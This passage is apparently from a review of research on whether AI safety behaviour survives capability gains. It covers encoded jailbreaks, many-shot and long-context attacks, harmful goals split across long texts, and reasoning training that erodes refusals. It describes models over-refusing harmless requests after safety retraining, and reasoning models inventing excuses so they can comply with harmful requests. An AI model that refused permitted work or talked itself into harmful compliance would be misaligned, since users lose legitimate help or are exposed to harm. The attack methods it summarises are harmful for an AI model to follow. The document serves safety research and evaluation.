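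The most detailed evidence comes from an Anthropic paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used codes, on five Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Instead of harmful requests, the paper used five sets of multiple-choice science questions and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with the maximum thinking allowance.

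To find out why, the researchers examined transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Decoding success correlated with accuracy on the questions at 0.793, and Opus 4.5 decoded four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. From Sonnet 4 onwards, jailbreaks without a code reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. The accuracy loss from complex codes shrank more gradually as the models improved.

Of the three factors, this experiment covers understanding (u) and competence (q) but not compliance (c), since the questions gave the models little reason to refuse. If compliance were the same for both models, Opus 4.6's smaller loss of accuracy would by itself make its attack success rate about 38% higher than Haiku 4.5's (0.923 / 0.669 ≈ 1.38). This estimate is rough, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer and the averages include jailbreaks without codes. Zhu and colleagues conclude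 that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a powerful model less competent.

### Separating reading from refusing

A model's decoding rate can understate how much it understands if it refuses to write out text that it can decode. Maskey and colleagues asked models to decode harmless and harmful texts, but not to act on them. Across four simple codes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of harmless texts exactly but only 46% of harmful instructions. GPT-4o's figures were 48% and 42%. Both kinds of text used the same codes, so refusal probably explains much of Claude's drop. It may also explain why GPT-5 decoded fewer harmful requests than a small Llama model in the experiment by Handa and colleagues. If GPT-5 declined to write out some requests that it understood, its conditional refusal rate was based on too few requests.

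Exact decoding is also too strict a test of whether a model understands a request. In another code that Handa and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 8% of the requests exactly but, according to the judge, fulfilled 66%. The judge may have made many errors, but after reading some of the replies, Handa and colleagues think it more likely that the model worked out the meaning from fragments.

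Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, avoided both problems by testing understanding without letting the model reply. The model saw a request disguised by unusual spelling, such as Arabic written in Latin letters, along with four possible meanings, and the test recorded which meaning the model gave the highest probability. Ten open models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), also answered 200 harmful requests in each form of writing, giving 12,000 replies in total.

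On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% in Latin letters. However, 64.2% of the replies were off topic, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 replies contained specific harmful content. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack would therefore give a misleading success rate of about 75% for the requests in Latin letters. The models could often identify what a request meant but didn't use that understanding in their replies. Where the recognition test worked, they refused 18.0% of the requests they had recognised and 8.1% of the others.

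This makes the conditional refusal rate harder to define, because it depends on what counts as understanding a request. If a model counts as understanding whenever it can pick out the meaning, the rate is 18%. If it counts only when its reply deals with the request, the rate is far higher. For Arabic in Latin letters, 25.4% of replies were refusals and 5.0% addressed the request without refusing, so refusals made up about 84% of the replies that engaged with it. Bin Safi warns that the second measure is circular, because it treats every refusal as proof that the model understood the request.

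In 11 of 15 tests, models refused more often when they first rewrote the encoded request in its normal script and then answered their own version. In one case, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. The refusal training was still there, but the encoded text hadn't triggered it. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reported a compatible result in three small open models, where encoding harmful requests reduced the strength of an internal signal linked to refusal. The reduction ranged from 66% to 88%.

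A model that understands more encoded requests can address more of them even if it is just as likely to refuse the ones it understands, as two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 show. When requests were in Arabic written in Latin letters, the version with 4 billion parameters refused 24% and addressed another 5%, while the version with 27 billion refused 74% and addressed 14%. Refusals made up about 83% of the replies in which the smaller model engaged with the request, either by refusing or addressing it, and 84% for the larger one. The larger model still addressed nearly three times as many requests because it engaged with so many more. Only 4.0% of its replies contained specific harmful content. The pattern doesn't hold at every size, since the version with 1 billion parameters refused 56% and addressed almost none of the rest.

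A high refusal rate can also be misleading. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the researchers encoded both sets with look-alike characters, Llama refused 99% of each, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and only 30% of the harmless ones. Llama is slightly safer by the usual measure, but unlike Qwen, it had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. All four models could decode most of the text, so testing only their decoding wouldn't have revealed this difference.

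Most of the effect on Llama came from the text surrounding the request. Adding the attack's standard wording while leaving the requests in plain characters raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. As with CipherChat, comparing plain requests with a complete attack doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding.

The studies differ in what they can say about each factor:

| Study | How it measures reading | Does it count refusals separately? |
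|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Natural and relevant replies | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Exam questions in the same code, incoherent replies | Yes |
| Handa and colleagues | Harmful requests decoded | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Harmful requests recovered | No, it combines them with failures to decode |
| Zhu and colleagues | Decoding in transcripts of science questions | No, it doesn't test refusal |
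| Maskey and colleagues | Harmless texts decoded | Only by inference from the drop on harmful texts |
| Bin Safi | Recognition of meaning without a reply | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decoding checks on both sets of requests | Yes, for harmful and harmless requests |

The two studies that best separate the effects of capability and safety training, by Bin Safi and by Zhang and colleagues, used small open models. Experiments on more powerful systems tend to use cruder measures, and most compare models that also differ in their safety training. GPT-5's near-perfect record might come from better reasoning, training on encoded requests, or both.

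In one comparison, Nguyen and colleagues kept the safety training fixed by attacking the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode on and off. They encoded the requests in one to six layers of code. Thinking lowered the attack success rate with one layer but raised it with two or more. It also moved the peak from two layers to three and raised it to just over 65%. The overload explanation roughly predicts this pattern but doesn't account for the higher peak, which may arise because a thinking model also gives more competent answers. A tester who used only single-layer codes would therefore conclude that safety behaviour had survived the extra thinking, even though a test with three layers would show that it had not.

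## Experiments with long contexts

Other attacks depend on how much text a model can take in. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes how context windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million. (A token is a word or part of a word.) People can now give a model several novels or a whole codebase, and attackers can send prompts that would have been too long for earlier models.

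An attack that takes up 70,000 tokens can't be run on an older model that accepts only 4,000, so the tester has no "before" score to show whether safety behaviour survived. Recording the older model's attack success rate as zero because the attack was impossible makes almost any later success look like a loss of safety. Comparing the models only at lengths they both accept leaves out any attack that needs the longer window. Testing a single model while filling more and more of its window avoids the problem.

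### Many-shot jailbreaking

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without a change to its parameters. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word. Performance usually improves with more examples, so a longer context window makes this ability more useful.

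Anil and colleagues attacked models' refusals with prompts that contained many invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, followed by the request they wanted the model to fulfil. The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256, on tasks that ranged from insulting users to producing violent and deceitful content. The success rate on harmful requests was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give the undesirable answers.

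The effect of adding examples was regular enough to fit a formula called a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, E is an average over requests, and n is the number of examples. The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely and falls towards zero as that answer becomes certain. C sets the height at which the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and K is a floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic, and C sets the line's intercept and α its slope.

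With invented values of 8 for C, 0.5 for α and zero for K, the harmful answer has a typical probability of about 2% after 4 examples, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. These aren't attack success rates, because a model can comply in many different wordings, but they show changes that counting harmful replies would miss. For instance, going from one example to two raises the probability about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.35%, yet a tester who sampled 100 replies in each case would probably see no harmful ones.

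Anil and colleagues found similar curves for harmless tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions. They took this as some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without damaging an ability that users want.

They also compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to need fewer examples because they learned faster from the prompt, and so had a larger α. In the experiments with codes, greater ability mainly let a model understand more requests. Here the model can understand the final request even without the examples, and compliance rises because the model is good at learning from them. The conditional refusal rate therefore can't separate ability from safety behaviour as neatly as it does for codes.

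### Safety training and the slope

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve as a model went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither reduced the slope. In tests with up to 30 examples, training the model to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples had much the same effect.

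The formula shows how much protection a higher intercept gives. If K is zero, the number of examples an attacker needs is

n = (C / L)^(1/α),

where L is the value of the left side at which the attack works well enough. Doubling C multiplies the required number by 2^(1/α), which is four if α is 0.5 but only two if α is 1. The same increase in the intercept therefore gives less protection to a model that learns faster from examples, as the larger Claude models did.

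A high intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because the attacker cannot fit enough examples into it. If the developer then lengthens the window without changing the slope, the same safety training can become inadequate. Anil and colleagues add that attackers can lower the intercept again by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) offers a possible explanation for this pattern. Fine-tuning may change only how much weight a model initially gives to each possible task, and leave its knowledge of those tasks intact. A safety-trained model would then start out strongly inclined to refuse, but enough examples of compliance in the prompt could outweigh that inclination.

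Ackerman and Panickssery obtained a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on about 4,000 examples that mixed many-shot attacks, each ending in a proper response, with ordinary conversations. They then attacked it with 48 examples of an assistant insulting users, and an automated judge rated 100% of its replies appropriate, up from 4% before the training. On three sets of harmful questions, the share of appropriate replies rose from 56%, 71% and 79% to 98%, 99% and 96%. Additional examples also had less effect on the likelihood of a harmful answer, and on three of the four datasets they no longer increased it. The model did as well as before on a test of in-context learning and refused fewer harmless requests.

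So training can change the slope, at least in a small model. But Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested with no more than 48, so their tests stayed within the lengths the model had trained on. Anil and colleagues had trained with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the difference in results may instead come from their training data, which included attacks with many different markers for who was speaking. Either way, their experiment provides little evidence about whether the training would still work in a much longer context window.

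Their own projection suggests that the training might not prevent jailbreaks in longer prompts. On one set of harmful questions, the slope was still unfavourable after training, and they estimated that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projected failure may occur well within the context windows of other models.

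Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a filter that removes the standard speaker markers from a user's text. On its own, it stopped nearly all the jailbreaks on the three sets of harmful questions, even when the attacker substituted other markers. They suspect the substitutes failed partly because the model was too weak to understand them. A more capable model might understand them easily, which would make the same filter less effective.

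Developers can also add text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues found that, against an attack with 205 examples, adding examples of refusals lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings lowered it to 2%. They did not measure how much the warnings interfered with ordinary use. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes appending a single example of a refusal, which takes up the same space however long the attack is.

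### Examples or length?

Kim and colleagues filled the context windows of Llama and Qwen models with different kinds of material and then made 50 harmful requests, all of which had drawn refusals in a preliminary check. Harmless questions and answers jailbroke the models about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models, although the account based on in-context learning implies that harmful examples should work better. Repeating a single example or using meaningless text also worked. The number of examples mattered much less than the total length.

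The researchers concluded that length is the main cause, but in most of their experiments the prompt also included an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour. Jailbreak success then often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit of the context window. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly kept refusing until near the limit. Length seems to have weakened refusals most when something else in the prompt was also weakening them.

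Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, harmful examples made the model more likely to comply and harmless ones had little effect, as in-context learning would predict. Tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable after harmless ones. Mismatched generalisation would produce this pattern if the safety training had covered the known attack but not long prompts in general.

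Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, stated a harmful goal openly and surrounded it with harmless text on a related subject instead of hostile material. The table gives the attack success rates on 80 requests, with many-shot jailbreaking for comparison.

| Model | Short prompt | Long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
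| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

Gemini was the safest of the four models when the extra text was harmless and the least safe under many-shot jailbreaking, so results from one long-context attack can't be assumed to hold for others. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but it also became worse at carrying out the requests, so its attack success rate fell slightly. A tester who looked only at that rate would have recorded a small improvement in safety.

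The attack succeeded less often when the goal came after the long text, and Shah and colleagues suggest that applications handling long documents should place the user's request last.

They disagree with Kim and colleagues about irrelevant text, which had much less effect than related text when they tried it on Llama 3.1 8B. The two groups used different filler, and the hostile instruction in Kim and colleagues' experiments may explain some of the difference. Both results still imply that refusals can weaken in a long prompt that contains no harmful examples. Long documents and long histories of actions are normal in everyday use, so the problem could arise without an attacker, and a tester who only makes short, direct requests could miss it. In early experiments with agents, Shah and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when they asked directly but was more likely to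 comply when the same task was part of a long sequence of actions.

### Harmful goals that a model has to infer

In all these experiments the harmful request appears in the prompt. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests that the model had to infer. They split each of 100 harmful requests into pieces, none of which stated the whole goal. They scattered the pieces through passages from books and ended with a neutral question, so the model had to find the pieces and combine them. Some versions had two pieces that fitted together, and others had three that formed a chain. The hardest had four, and the model also had to supply a missing idea that connected them.

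For comparison, a fourth version put the complete request in one place in the text. Fu and colleagues ran all four versions with 0, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens of background text, which made 1,200 prompts for each of 15 models. An automated judge scored every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it fully served the harmful goal, so a "safe" answer could be a refusal, a partial answer or a confused one. The table shows the average share of safe answers.

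| Background text | Goal stated explicitly | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

At 64,000 tokens, the models answered safely 95% of the time when the goal was explicit and 40% to 45% of the time when they had to infer it. The gap averaged 52.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.2 to 56.1), compared with 44.4 points with no background text. Most of the gap therefore comes from having to infer the goal, and the long context adds a smaller amount.

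Fu and colleagues checked whether models could find and combine the pieces by splitting up harmless goals on similar subjects in the same way and giving them to three of the models. GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reconstructed at least 95% of the harmless goals at every length. With four pieces and 64,000 tokens, it reconstructed all of them, but only 40% of its answers to the harmful goals were safe. If it reconstructed the harmful goals equally well, its conditional refusal rate was at most 40%, and probably lower because some of the safe answers may not have been refusals. Gemini 3 Flash also reconstructed at least 95% of the harmless goals, but at 64,000 tokens only 2% to 14% of its answers to the harmful ones were safe.

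These models could evidently do the inference, and some could also judge the result when reminded to. Fu and colleagues added a standing instruction to consider whether the combined information might cause harm, and the average safe share rose from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the instruction gave it no new ability, so it probably could have applied the safety rule earlier but didn't. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 also refused 13.3% of sensitive but harmless questions, up from 2.3%.

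Other results fit the overload explanation better. At 64,000 tokens, the safe share for the larger GPT-oss-120b was 12% at its lowest thinking setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. In the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b, the most common failure at the lowest setting was putting the pieces together without recognising the goal as harmful, which happened in 72.7% of cases, compared with 13.0% at the highest setting. Each explanation may be right for different models.

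Additional safety training carried over only partly to goals the model had to infer. Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model and two versions that other researchers had retrained for safety. The retraining raised the share of safe responses for explicit goals from 72% to 100% in both versions. For inferred goals, it raised the share from 34.2% to 82.3% in one version and 55.0% in the other, a difference that a test using only explicit goals would not have shown. Both versions also refused far more harmless requests (41.2% and 36.4%, compared with 1.6% for the original), so some of the improvement may be general caution.

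The experiment is better evidence of whether models recognise harm than of how much help an attacker would get. In Fu and colleagues' published examples, the pieces already contain much of the harmful information, and a model that fulfils the goal is largely organising what the user supplied. More than half of the divided requests (53.7%) also had a warning sign in at least one piece, so the models often had some evidence of harm before combining anything.

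The effect of model size varied. With no background text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers to 81% of the inferred goals on average, compared with 75% for the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku was safer, with 71% to Sonnet's 52%. The order of the two GPT-oss models also reversed, but the differences were smaller. On a second set of 100 requests, however, the larger GPT-oss model was clearly safer at 64,000 tokens, so the reversal may depend on the requests.

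### Two pairs of successive releases

The 15 models include two pairs of successive releases, which allow small before-and-after comparisons. The table shows the share of safe answers, with the figures for inferred goals averaged over the three ways of dividing the goals.

| Model | Explicit, no background | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no background | Inferred, 16,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
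|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 91% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

GPT-5.2 improved on its predecessor at every length when it had to infer the goal. Gemini 3 Flash improved with no background text but did worse in both longer settings. When the goal was stated and there was no background text, all four models scored 100%, so this simplest version of the test would not have shown either change.

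The decline in Gemini's safety on inferred goals may have happened because the newer model understood more of them, not because it was more willing to help. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled 94% of the inferred harmful goals and reconstructed about 98% of the harmless ones, which suggests that it complied with roughly 96% of the harmful goals it understood. Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled 78% of the harmful goals, so its rate of compliance would have been the same if it had understood only about 81% of them. Fu and colleagues didn't run the check with harmless goals on the older model, so their data don't rule this out.

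Better understanding alone is a much less plausible explanation for explicit goals. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled 9% of them and Gemini 3 Flash 45%. If understanding alone explained the increase, the older model would have identified at most about a fifth of the goals stated in full, yet it found and assembled the pieces of at least 78% of the scattered goals. The newer model is therefore probably more compliant with explicit goals.

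Even so, neither pair can show how the capability gain affected safety. By the leaderboard scores that Fu and colleagues cite, GPT-5.2 was hardly more capable than GPT-5.1, with 8 more points for mathematics and 6 more for long queries. Gemini 3 Flash gained 61 and 53 points. The larger gain may have done more damage, but each company may also have changed its safety training at the same time. Separating the two effects would require testing the new model with the old safety training, which only the developer could produce.

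## The same model tested before and after reasoning is added

Researchers can avoid most of the problems of comparing successive releases by testing one fully safety-trained model before and after adding reasoning. They can add it through reasoning training, which changes the model's weights, or through extra thinking time, which does not. So far, reasoning training has often removed refusals when researchers did not renew the safety training, while extra thinking time has mostly made models harder to attack or had little effect.

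### Refusals lost through harmless training

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared open models with versions that various developers had trained to reason about maths, science or code. None of this training was meant to affect safety. They gave each model 313 harmful requests in plain language, and an automated judge rated the final answers from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), ignoring the written reasoning. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning versions to 60–95%.

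These figures, which Yong and Bach call attack success rates, are values of H, the rate for openly stated requests, because nobody attacked the models. H rose by more than 55 percentage points, which exceeds any sensible tolerance.

The loss occurred across developers and training methods. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families and had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, some by reinforcement learning and some by both. One model, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 examples.

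The exact percentages depend partly on how the test was set up. The threshold for an unsafe answer was 2 on the five-point scale, so mildly harmful answers counted, and every model had to stop thinking after 500 tokens. A higher threshold would probably have shown a smaller loss of safety. But under 5% of the original models' answers were unsafe by the same threshold, so it can't explain the difference between the two versions.

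The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the 313 requests, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. Of the three factors in the attack success rate, understanding was close to complete, so the increase must have come mainly from compliance. The original models could read these plain requests too, so the increase didn't come from being able to read more of them, as it often could when a stronger model was given encoded requests.

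The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that this was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, which the request hadn't mentioned, and it answered. Other models wrote that a question was hypothetical or that there might be legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the excuses resemble the cover stories that attackers invent. They searched s1.1's training data for the most common excuses and found none, so the model had not simply copied them.

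They had GPT-5 check the reasoning for such excuses, after testing it against 250 examples they had labelled by hand. It found excuses behind 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. For each model, GPT-5 found no excuse behind at least 40% of the unsafe answers, so something else must also have weakened the refusals.

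### Compliance and perceived harm inside the model

Yong and Bach looked for that something in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They used pairs of opposite instructions to make the original Qwen model either comply or refuse, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of activations that goes with compliance. They found a second direction for perceived harm by making the model label questions safe or unsafe. The score for a direction at layer l is

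score = (h · v) / ‖V‖,

where h is the model's activation at that layer, v is the direction there, and ‖V‖ is the overall size of the direction across all layers. A high score means that the activation points strongly the same way as the direction.

At the last token of a harmful request, the compliance score was strongly negative for the original model and strongly positive for the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, which had been trained to reason. The trained model had not yet written any reasoning at that point, so the training itself had made it more inclined to comply.

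The model's excuses then further increased its compliance. In 102 examples, Yong and Bach stopped the model after a self-jailbreaking sentence and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten ones changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1, both within the margin of error. The rise in compliance is the more informative result, because a sentence suggesting that the user is innocent would be expected to lower perceived harm. When the researchers artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, the model refused more often.

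Most of this analysis concerns a single small model. It supports the view that training makes the model more compliant in general and that the model's own reasoning then supplies justifications. It doesn't show how much each effect contributes in other models.

### Other explanations for the loss

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, locate the failure at a different point, the last few tokens before the answer. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the thinking, levelled off at about the value found in safer models, and then fell sharply at those last tokens. Reasoning models with good safety scores showed little or no drop.

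They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. They acknowledge that disabling heads can damage other abilities, and that models can partly compensate for the loss.

The two accounts disagree about when the inclination to refuse weakens. Yong and Bach describe it as weakening gradually as excuses accumulate, whereas Yin and colleagues find it nearly intact until the end of the reasoning. Both may be right, since they measured different quantities, mostly in different models. Yin and colleagues also trained their probe on the final tokens of other texts, so its readings may be less reliable in the middle of a long piece of reasoning. Both accounts imply that safety knowledge remains in the model after reasoning training but no longer controls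 the answer.

A third group doubts that the thinking matters much. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models and found that they could usually predict from a model's activations at the first token of its thinking whether it would refuse. Balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and answers equally, reached about 88%. When they cut the thinking off after a fifth of its length and generated several answers from that point, the model nearly always made the same choice each time about whether to refuse. Only 15% to 34% of the pieces of reasoning ever switched between refusing and complying, and most of those switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

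This fits the compliance score that Yong and Bach recorded before the model did any thinking. It fits less well with their claim that excuses cause harmful answers. But that claim covers only some of those answers, and thinking could still change a minority of decisions if a probe is right 88% of the time.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a fourth explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*, which is that fine-tuning on harmless data is dangerous when it teaches a model to answer requests it would have refused. If a developer trains a model to answer harmless questions it wrongly refused, the model might learn something specific to those questions, or it might learn to refuse fewer requests in general, including harmful ones.

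Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmless questions that it initially refused at almost the same rate, 94% and 91%. The questions in the first set were easy to recognise by a superficial pattern, and after training on them the model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. After training on the second set, which had no such pattern, it failed to refuse 69%. They ran each version only once and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

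The theory is persuasive for the data Wang and colleagues built, but it doesn't obviously explain the loss that Yong and Bach found. Safety-trained models don't normally refuse maths problems, so maths training gives them few refusals to unlearn. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary harmless data did only modest damage. But every example in reasoning training teaches the model to think first instead of answering at once. The original safety training taught the model to refuse immediately and had no examples of what to do after several paragraphs of thought. If this caused the loss, it is a case of mismatched generalisation in which the unfamiliar element is the model's own reasoning.

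### Whether the training method matters

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that the loss of safety comes from imitation, not from learning to reason. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward only when a program confirms that its maths answer or code is correct. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model. On five sets of harmful requests, this training maintained or improved safety.

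Their theory treats a reply as one of several possible paths. If g is a path's chance of earning the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

new probability = old probability × exp(g / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Safety falls only if unsafe paths earn more reward than safe ones. Take an invented model that refuses a request 90% of the time. If neither refusing nor complying earns a reward, it will still refuse 90% of the time after training. If complying always earned the reward and refusing never did, with β at 0.5, the refusal rate would fall to about 55%.

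Maths training doesn't reward any response to a harmful request, so the theory predicts no loss of jailbreak resistance. But that prediction is based on the ideal result for each prompt separately. In a real network, the same weights handle maths problems and harmful requests, so training on maths can still change how the model responds to harmful requests.

The experimental evidence also conflicts. Yong and Bach observed self-jailbreaking in two groups of models whose reasoning training had used only reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the models had different starting points. Of the six reinforcement-trained models that Cho and colleagues list, three started from versions that had not been tuned as general assistants and probably had fewer refusals to lose. The strength of the penalty may also matter. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may well weaken safety behaviour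 less than imitation does, but these results don't show that it reliably preserves that behaviour.

### Repairing the damage

Yong and Bach prevented most of the loss by retraining s1.1 from the original Qwen model with examples of careful reasoning about safety mixed into the 1,000 science and maths problems. With 50 safety examples, the new version refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on science and maths. It still made excuses in about 37% of its safe replies, but its compliance score was lower and the excuses no longer led to harmful answers.

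Yin and colleagues repaired two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 700 examples out of 40,000, choosing those where the predicted chance of refusal had dropped furthest. On one set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the other. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by a percentage point or less. (The starting rates are about half the lowest that Yong and Bach report for any reasoning model, including others from DeepSeek, so the measured size of the loss depends a good deal on the requests and the judge.)

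These repairs look less complete when the tests include harmless requests. Ri and colleagues trained four reasoning models on the dataset Yong and Bach had drawn their 50 examples from, then tested the models on 2,500 difficult harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, before | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 45.5% |
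| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

The first three models became safer partly by refusing more of everything. GPT-OSS-20B, which had been the safest, went from fulfilling about a quarter of the harmful requests to nearly three-quarters. OpenAI had already given it safety training, and the new examples contained reasoning written by a different model. So even training meant to improve safety can displace earlier safety training that worked better.

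Yong and Bach added their examples during reasoning training, while Ri and colleagues retrained finished models, which may explain part of the difference. Safety training may also work better when the model is trained on its own reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than imitation did, including imitation of this same dataset, and preserved more of their reasoning ability.

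### More thinking time with the same weights

Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, changing only how much thinking they requested. They didn't train the models against the attacks. In one group of experiments, an attacker planted text in a maths problem to make the model give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as thinking time increased. When the wrong answer took some work to produce, such as seven times the right one, the attack's success rate rose at first, because a model that thought very little couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction.

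Results on harmful requests were mixed. On a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 requests, the models gave better answers as they reasoned longer, even when the score covered only the worst tenth of their replies to each request. An adaptive attacker with up to 25 attempts usually succeeded quickly, and longer reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the grading than to the models. Many of the requests concerned information with legitimate uses, and once the attacker had removed the harmful purpose from the wording, an answer might not break any rule.

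The researchers also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling them which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

| Level of thinking | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
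| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The benefit is real but modest. If each attempt has a fixed, independent chance of success, that chance is about 9% at the lowest level and 4% at the highest, so someone with 50 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time at the lowest level and still about 90% at the highest. The averages are also imprecise because they are based on 20 successes, and the three middle levels can't be told apart.

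Thinking time also creates weaknesses. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that shortened o1-mini's thinking and so removed much of the protection it gave, though the attack worked less well on o1-preview. They also found that, at every level of thinking except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on replies with unusually long thinking than on typical ones. In some of these cases, the model seemed stuck in an unproductive loop. Asking for more thinking on every request will usually make a model more robust, but long reasoning doesn't show that a particular answer is safe.

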